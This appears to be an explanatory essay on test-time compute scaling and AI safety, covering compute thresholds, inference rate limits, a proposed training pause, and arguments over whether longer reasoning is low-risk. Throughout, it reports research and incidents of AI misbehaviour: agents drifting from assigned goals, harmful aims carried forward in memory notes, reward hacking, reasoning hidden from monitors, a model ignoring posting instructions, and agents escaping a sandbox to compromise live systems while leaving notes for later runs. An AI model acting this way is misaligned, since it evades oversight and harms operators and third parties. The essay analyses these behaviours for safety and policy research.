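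A developer could try the same with a language model. Suppose the model solves one kind of mathematics problem once in 100 attempts. Given 500 attempts at each problem, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct solution, which a proof checker can pick out. The developer trains the next model on those solutions, and that model succeeds once in ten attempts. It needs only 44 attempts for the same 99% chance, so the developer can use the remaining attempts on harder problems and repeat the cycle.

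This works best where a program can check the answers. For essays or strategic advice, the developer would have to rely on a fallible grader, and the next model would learn to repeat the grader's mistakes. Ord also warns that progress might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. As of October 2025, he had not yet seen a laboratory succeed with the full cycle in language models. If one does, he expects progress to speed up considerably, because the AI would be improving its own general abilities.

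Falling prices make the attempt more attractive. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard collection of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gave a factor of 32,000, and leaving out one outlying score level reduced that to 27. Developers have also been training smaller models on more text, which makes each generated token cheaper. These trends would make the cycle cheaper to run, but they don't show that anyone is running it.

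The cycle could also make models harder to oversee. If developers train the next model to give the answers without the reasoning that led to them, a monitor will have less to read, even though the model is doing equally difficult work.

The EU's count of training compute includes the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. A small model could therefore learn from a very large model's answers and remain below the threshold. Caparelli Piochi says that addressing this would need separate rules on where a model's training data came from.

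The timing of oversight is another difficulty. Ord writes that the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a company could make large advances without outsiders knowing. The European Commission is somewhat stricter and expects developers to report models during training, but only those they plan to put on the market. A model that a company kept for its own use, perhaps to write training data, might escape notice. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their best internal systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

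### Rules for inference itself

A compute total that also counted inference would still be a poor measure of danger. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so a model's inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the hypothetical model with 15 trillion training tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot could reach that number by answering harmless questions, while a single 50-million-token hacking run would use about a millionth as much computation as the training. Even the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes effort would use only 0.3% as much.

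A limit on compute per task would track the danger more closely, but regulators would then be judging how people use a model as well as the model itself. Ord's essay for Forethought calls this a different and more difficult kind of rule. He suggests instead keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for all models and adding one of perhaps 10²⁴ for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so in practice the second threshold would replace the first and cover many more developers.

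Caparelli Piochi would instead make developers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set for a single call to a model, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Developers would also keep full reasoning logs for high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request. These rules need no new technology, but a limit on each call doesn't cap the total reasoning of an agent that makes hundreds of calls. At 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls use 50 million tokens.

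Developers could add such commitments to their own safety frameworks without waiting for a law. They would have to state clearly that a larger test-time compute budget can trigger new tests, because Google maintained that the extra capability of its updated Deep Think mode did not trigger the tests in its framework.

The widest survey of the options, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already sells or runs the underlying technology. For example, providers count tokens for billing and can suspend a customer's account. Ansari stresses that this shows only that the technology exists, and separately rates how well each measure would work against different kinds of adversary.

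Providers already cap the rate of computation by limiting how much each customer can process per minute. In May 2026, Anthropic's published limits ranged from 30,000 input tokens a minute for its lowest tier to as many as 10 million for a higher one. An agent reading 50 million tokens would need about 28 hours at the first rate and five minutes at the second. A regulator could lower such limits without any new equipment, and Ansari cites earlier work that treats them as a possible tool for international agreements.

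However, a cap on how fast a customer can use compute doesn't limit the total they use. An attacker can wait, or open ten accounts and finish in a tenth of the time. A low cap would also slow down customers with large, legitimate jobs. A cap would probably work best together with identity checks and a running total for each customer, so that a provider could ask questions when someone uses a lot of compute on a suspicious task.

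All of this depends on the provider's cooperation. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 measures as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only 3 against one with a state's resources. If a state runs the model on its own computers, none is adequate and 17 don't work at all. Rate limits are one of the three that still have some value, because even a state may need a commercial provider to operate at very large scale.

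Regulators also can't monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and some networks split a single request between computers in several countries. Closer monitoring would also intrude on privacy because inspecting individual requests, unlike inspecting a company's training run, shows a regulator what people ask. Ansari compares this legally to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy law would allow it.

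### What a pause on training would allow

Some groups want to stop the training of more powerful models. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can do it safely. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, that uses more than 10²³ operations.

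All three limits apply to training, so by themselves they would let people keep running existing models for longer, in larger teams and with better search. By Ord's rule of thumb, a permitted model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match a forbidden one trained with 10²⁵ if it used about 27 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla thinks diminishing returns slightly weaken Ord's worry that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷, but still recommends considering the possible gains when choosing the limits.

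The agreement's effect on the cycle of reasoning and retraining would depend on which operations inspectors count toward the post-training limit. A model with 100 billion parameters can generate 500 billion tokens with 10²³ operations. If the limit covers generating training data, producing that many tokens would leave no operations for the training itself. If it covers only weight updates, the developer could train on about 170 billion tokens and use unlimited inference to find the best ones.

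## Arguments over treating test-time scaling as low-risk

A pause that covers only training makes the most sense if running a model for longer is less dangerous than training a stronger one. Several writers have argued that it is less dangerous, some as early as 2023, so there is now evidence to test their arguments against.

### Unchanged weights

In a 2023 post, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini imagine that an advanced model has developed goals of its own. Someone puts it inside an agent and asks the agent to organise a Valentine's Day party. The model might write a party plan that secretly promotes its own goals, but they think this would be very difficult:

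1. The model's weights do not change while the agent runs.
2. The model can therefore follow a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory.
3. The memory is ordinary text, so the plan would not be secret.

They add that nobody tells the model its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That fairly described many early agents, but developers now train models to act as agents and tell them which tools they have.

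Safety on a small budget doesn't guarantee safety on a large one, contrary to a simpler version of the argument, which holds that a model learns no new goals without training and so stays safe. Fixed weights guarantee only that the model will respond to the same text with the same probabilities. A long run fills the model's context with text that no short test contained, including its own notes and mistakes.

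Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether that text can change the goal an agent pursues. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio, usually with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour low emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total money

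An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0, and one with 30% in the wrong stocks scores 0.3. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0.

The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, which is a milder failure than adopting a new goal. Although the experiments used 2025 models and ten runs each, they show that an agent's behaviour can drift from its assigned goal with no change to its weights, and that the size of this effect depends heavily on the model.

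In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) instructed an agent to have a harmful aim but gave it no means of acting on that aim in its first session. A second agent, with normal instructions and an unrelated task, then started work with the same memory. The second agent carried out the harmful aim in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions had stated it explicitly, and in 18% when they had described only the first agent's values. Some aims persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

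The notes were readable, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted, but readers didn't always recognise them as dangerous. In one comparison, an AI auditor that checked the notes cut the success rate from 71% to 34%. With the memory tool removed, the rate was still 11%, because the agents left notes in ordinary files instead. The experiment shows that an aim can outlast a session without any training. It doesn't suggest that well-behaved models invent such aims, because the effect disappeared when Das and colleagues took the harmful aim out of the first agent's instructions.

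### Readable steps and weaker models

A more ambitious argument is that, at a given level of ability, relying more on agents and less on larger models is safer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made it in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). An agent can break a problem into tasks that people understand and pass the results along in a form people can read. If such agents work well, developers can reach the same level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thinks more complex models are more likely to hide their real aims, provided that developers optimise each model as a single unit.

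Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree, and add that people can give such an agent its goal in plain language. Researchers training a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over instead. An agent that understands "put the red bricks on the blue ones" would know that flipping doesn't count.

They quantify the benefit by adapting an estimate from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on people building artificial general intelligence and on the earlier steps having happened.

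| Step | Carlsmith | With a smaller benefit from agents | With a larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

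The risk falls about fivefold in one example and 200-fold in the other. The journal version, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, gives a reduction of roughly tenfold. The reductions are the pair's own judgements, so the arithmetic mainly shows how quickly moderate optimism at each step compounds. In a later reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini stressed that the claim covers loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

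A critic of Christiano's post replied that agents would not stay readable, because developers would get better results by training them end to end, which means rewarding them for the outcome of a whole task in a complicated environment. The critic argued that agents trained this way would learn to do more of their planning inside the network. Christiano had already limited his claim to agents built from understandable parts, so the two disagreed mainly about what developers would build.

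The critic was largely right on that question. Tillman observes that training now teaches models many of the most effective ways to use test-time compute, including how to work in a team of agents. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has doubled about every year since 2019. OpenAI was already reporting reward hacking in o1 in 2024, though Christiano had thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

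The readability argument still has some force, because models do their longest work in text. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but its estimated limit when it can't write out its reasoning is tasks that take a person about 19 minutes. The two figures come from different sets of tasks. Plain-language goals have proved less reliable than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped. OpenAI's long-running model published its results elsewhere despite a clear English instruction to post them only on Slack.

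### A preview of the next model

Another argument, made soon after o1 was released, is that if a model with 100 times its usual test-time compute can do roughly what the next model will do with an ordinary amount, developers can look for a dangerous ability before they train the next model. They can also do so in a model whose behaviour they already know.

Without such a preview, the developer of a much larger model must handle several new abilities at once, in a system that has had no safety training yet. With a preview, each dangerous ability should first appear on its own, in an expensive form that few people can use. Supporters add that developers could give the older model extra compute and use it to help oversee the new one.

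The preview depends on performance continuing to rise with compute. Critics compare a weak model to a person who has failed to solve a problem in 20 years and probably won't solve it in 40, even if someone more capable could solve it in a month. Ord notes that gains often level off after compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. MIRI found that larger models get more out of each token on harder and longer tasks, so the preview is weakest on the tasks that matter most.

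Even without a plateau, the next model may use extra compute better than the current one. AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. Suppose the current model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in budget and the next one gains 15:

| | Usual budget | 100 times the usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20% | 40% |
| Next model | 40% | 70% |

The expensive run of the current model correctly predicts what the next model will do at its usual budget, but some users will give the next model 100 times that budget. Previewing that result would take 100,000 times the current model's usual budget, or $100,000 per attempt if an ordinary run costs $1.

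Testing can also be dangerous. Supporters of the argument suggest asking the model to design something harmful without building it, then checking the design in a simulation. This is harder with hacking, because the tester wants to know whether the agent can actually break in. Das and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had used an internal software registry to leave notes for agents in later runs.

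Even if containment succeeded, the evidence would be incomplete, because a preview measures only what a model can do. The next model could have the same abilities but be more willing to misuse them.

Christiano offers a different reason to expect smoother progress. If companies spend billions on larger models and almost nothing on agents, easy improvements pile up like "dry tinder", and a small later investment could release them all at once. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents in 2023 would slow it by half a day later. He also thinks an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the trade roughly breaks even:

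0.5 days regained × 2 = 1 day lost

He estimated the time regained at 0 to 0.9 days, so the result could be a clear loss or a clear gain. He tentatively leaned towards a gain, but strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a safety measure.

### Cost as a brake

The cost argument is strongest against the fear that the first human-level AI will immediately be copied in huge numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, estimated that the computing power used to create such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) argues that this is much less plausible if good performance takes about 1,000 times as much compute as expected, which would reduce 300 million copies to 300,000. Kidd is therefore less worried about huge numbers of human-level systems, and slightly more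 worried about a few that think better than any person.

Cost limits the use of test-time scaling less as prices fall. When Kidd wrote, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle at its most expensive setting. If prices fell tenfold a year, the rate Kidd gives, the same result would cost $30 two years later, or about $190 at Ord's slower estimate of fourfold a year.

Whether an AI system is too expensive also depends on what a person would charge for the same work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* accepts that developers can raise test-time compute only so far before the system costs too much to be useful. But an agent that spends $500 on a job for which a person would charge $3,000 is still cheap, even if it uses many tokens. Cost limits that agent's spread much less than it limited o3 on those puzzles, which people could solve far more cheaply.

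High prices also do little to restrain the richest actors. A commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that a leading laboratory could move its chips from development to inference and run a very large number of fast AIs. The commenter had mainly worried about laboratories and major governments from the start, so the cost argument didn't change their view of the risk.

High costs reduce the number of people who could do harm at scale, but they may also increase the advantage of the rich, who can pay for more capable models. Until recently, most users got much the same model. In October 2025, Ord noted that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference compute.

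### Abilities that appear after release

A developer can test a model honestly, release it, and later find that the test is out of date, although nobody has changed the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. What a model can do depends on the budget and on the program around it.
2. Before release, the developer tests only some budgets and programs.
3. Later users can spend more, pay lower prices and write better programs.

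A model that passes a safety test may become dangerous later. Brown makes a similar argument for reporting performance across a range of compute budgets. Tillman expects models to get better at using compute beyond their training budgets, partly through better management of long contexts and larger teams of agents. Some of these improvements will need new training, but people can add others to existing models.

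Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time with 10 million tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 percentage points. The developer sets the danger level at 20%, so it releases the model. Two years later, at Ord's rate, the same money buys 16 times as many tokens, and the success rate is about 22%. With a better agent program that gains 15 points per tenfold increase from the same starting point, the success rate is 28%.

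This matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can test it again, lower its compute budget or switch off access, as OpenAI did when its long-running model got around restrictions. A company that releases weights can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

This argument has limits too. Ord says getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering, so a small group with money may not be able to do it. If the original test already used a good agent program and a budget far above normal, there may be little more capability to gain.

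Being able to read an agent's reasoning doesn't prevent deliberate misuse of an open model, because the person misusing it can read the reasoning and continue anyway. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate could therefore be correct even if abilities that people unlock later pose a serious danger.

### More pressure on a flawed objective

Another argument against treating extra compute as low-risk is that a larger search is more likely to choose an option that scores well only by mistake, even if the model's weights and goals stay the same. The experiments with reward models and planners support this argument.

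The argument fails when an exact check decides the result. The safety-hacking experiment showed that it can also fail with an imperfect score, if the errors don't reach the top of the ranking.

Christiano would add that agents don't need a score. At each step, an agent can do what a sensible person would approve of, without anyone having to make the goal measurable. That is a good answer for an agent that follows a single course of action. But an agent that generates 1,000 plans and picks the best has to rank them, and if the ranking is flawed, the search will exploit those flaws even when the goal is in plain English. If developers trained the agent by rewarding outcomes, it may also have learned habits from a flawed score before anyone gave it a goal.

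### Safety methods that use more compute

Extra compute can also go into checking. Jesse Hoogland argues in *The Sweet Lesson* that safety methods should get better as people give them more compute. The title refers to computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that can use more computation tend to work best in the long run.

Several existing safety methods are meant to improve with more compute. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and a longer debate should give an honest debater more chances to expose a lie. In AI control, one team tries to make a model cause harm while another tries to stop it, and more rounds give a better estimate of how often the defence fails. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a guardrail that predicts the risk of harm and, in theory, converges on the right answer as its compute grows.

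How fast does a safety method have to improve? Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a high score, and a checker misses 10% of those plans. A search over 1,000 plans will contain an average of 0.01 harmful plans that the checker would approve:

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 10% = 0.01

If the system searches 10,000 plans instead, the checker has to cut its misses to 1% to keep that number the same. If the checker improves more slowly than this, the number rises even though the checker is getting better.

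*The Sweet Lesson* adds that a method should be safe at its limit, meaning that it would settle on the right answer given unlimited compute. Debate might not, because a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. A reader points out in a comment that training against a reward model has the same weakness, so putting compute and data into the judge as well as the model helps.

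### Gains that outlast the run

Developers can train the next model on the results of expensive runs. The arguments about fixed weights and high costs leave this out because they consider each run separately. In a comment on Kidd's post, the writer Gwern argued that such training is much of the point of a model like o1.

On this view, high costs give a laboratory reason to keep a model private, but they don't mean progress will be slow. A laboratory with a model that costs 1,000 times too much to sell could use it to train one that costs 100 times too much, then 10 times, and eventually one that is affordable. Outsiders would see only the last model and could not study the more expensive ones.

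Gwern also thinks that searching harder with a fixed model soon stops helping, which counts against treating long runs as a preview of much stronger models.

Other commenters replied that many subjects lack the reliable checks this cycle needs. Nobody can check a claim about what would have happened if a war had ended differently, and checking a prediction in biology may take months of lab work. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would be only one round of the cycle.

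If the cycle does work, it limits what the arguments for low risk can establish. The weights stay fixed during a run but change from one model to the next, so a bad habit that produces good results can be trained into the next model.

### Kidd's mixed assessment

Kidd weighed most of these considerations together in January 2025:

| Issue | What Kidd expected | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | General AI might arrive a year sooner | Set aside in the overall judgement |
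| Number of copies | Far fewer at first | Good |
| Overseeing reasoning | More useful, if developers ban reasoning that isn't in language | Good |
| Theft of weights | Easier to steal, but harder to use | Good overall |
| Interpreting the network | Smaller networks, perhaps with more packed into each part | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably more, mostly rewarding good reasoning steps | Good, but later judged bad |
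| Export controls | Governments would have to account for chips made for inference | Rules need to adapt |

The concern about theft comes from a proposed defence that limits how much data can leave a data centre. If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to steal a 1,000-gigabyte model but only 10 days to steal a 100-gigabyte model.

Kidd judged test-time scaling "weakly positive for AI safety" overall, on the assumption that reinforcement learning would reward the steps of a model's reasoning, which people could inspect, and not just the final answer. Kidd withdrew that assumption after a comment by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and now counts the extra reinforcement learning against test-time scaling.

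Commenters argued that rewarding only the final answer encourages the model to actually use the reasoning it writes, but also lets it discover strategies that people can't follow. Rewarding the steps encourages reasoning that looks right, whether or not it led to the answer. They said combining the two may be worse than rewarding the answer alone, because the model can earn reward from an unapproved strategy while making its written reasoning look acceptable.

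The benefit from oversight also depended on models reasoning in language. Kidd wanted developers to ban other forms of reasoning, but no general ban exists, and models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The smaller number of copies is a benefit, but it shrinks as prices fall. Now that the conclusion about reinforcement learning has been reversed, the "weakly positive" assessment depends mostly on how long these two benefits last.

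### Three uses of one model

With extra compute, the same model can be very safe or quite dangerous, depending on its task. Suppose a company uses one model in three ways. In the first, it makes 1,000 separate attempts to prove a theorem, with access only to a proof checker. In the second, it works for a week on a large software project with full network access. In the third, it runs a warehouse, where it simulates 1,000 possible plans before each decision and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

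| Claim | Proof attempts | Week-long coding | Simulated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests show how the fixed weights will behave | Yes, because each attempt starts afresh | Much less, because notes and mistakes build up | Partly, because new situations can mislead the world model |
| People or programs can check the part that matters | Yes, the whole proof | Only some of it | Only if they can read the predictions and judge them |
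| Smaller runs preview larger ones | Usually | Poorly, if problems take days to develop | Only if the company tries out the chosen plans |
| Cost limits use | Somewhat | Little, if the agent is cheaper than a programmer | Somewhat, because it pays for a search at every decision |
| A larger budget can unlock new abilities | Yes, but only to prove more | Yes, including harmful ones | Yes, including harmful plans |
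| More search strains the objective | Hardly, if the theorem is stated correctly | Yes, where weak tests decide what counts as finished | Yes, directly |
| The results can train the next model | Easily | Where tests are reliable | Yes, including the planner's mistakes |

Almost every argument for low risk holds for the proofs. The 999 failed attempts have no effect, and the company doesn't need to know what the model was thinking. The remaining risks are a wrongly stated theorem, a harmful use of a correct result, and a bug in the checker. If one attempt in 100,000 happened to trigger such a bug, 1,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of triggering it. The risk is higher if the company lets the model search the internet for ideas. The OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox had gone online to look for solutions to tasks they couldn't solve.

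The coding agent has the same weights, but that guarantees much less. By Friday it may be working from summaries it wrote on Monday, and a mistake in those summaries can influence it much as the old model's decisions influenced its successors in the stock-trading test. Showing that fewer than 1% of such weeks go wrong would take about 300 week-long runs without a failure, so the company would depend heavily on monitoring, limited permissions and the ability to stop the run.

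In the warehouse, the imagined plans are harmless until the agent chooses one. Suppose again that the world model wrongly makes one random plan in 10,000 look excellent, and that the agent always picks such a plan if it finds one. Over 20 decisions, the chance that the agent makes this mistake at least once is 2% if it considers ten plans per decision and 86% if it considers 1,000.

The company could go back to ten plans, but it would lose most of the benefit of planning. It could instead keep all 1,000 and add a separate check that rejects 99% of the misleading ones, which would also bring the chance down to about 2%. But the check has to make different mistakes from the world model, because if it relies on the same wrong prediction, it will approve the same bad plan.
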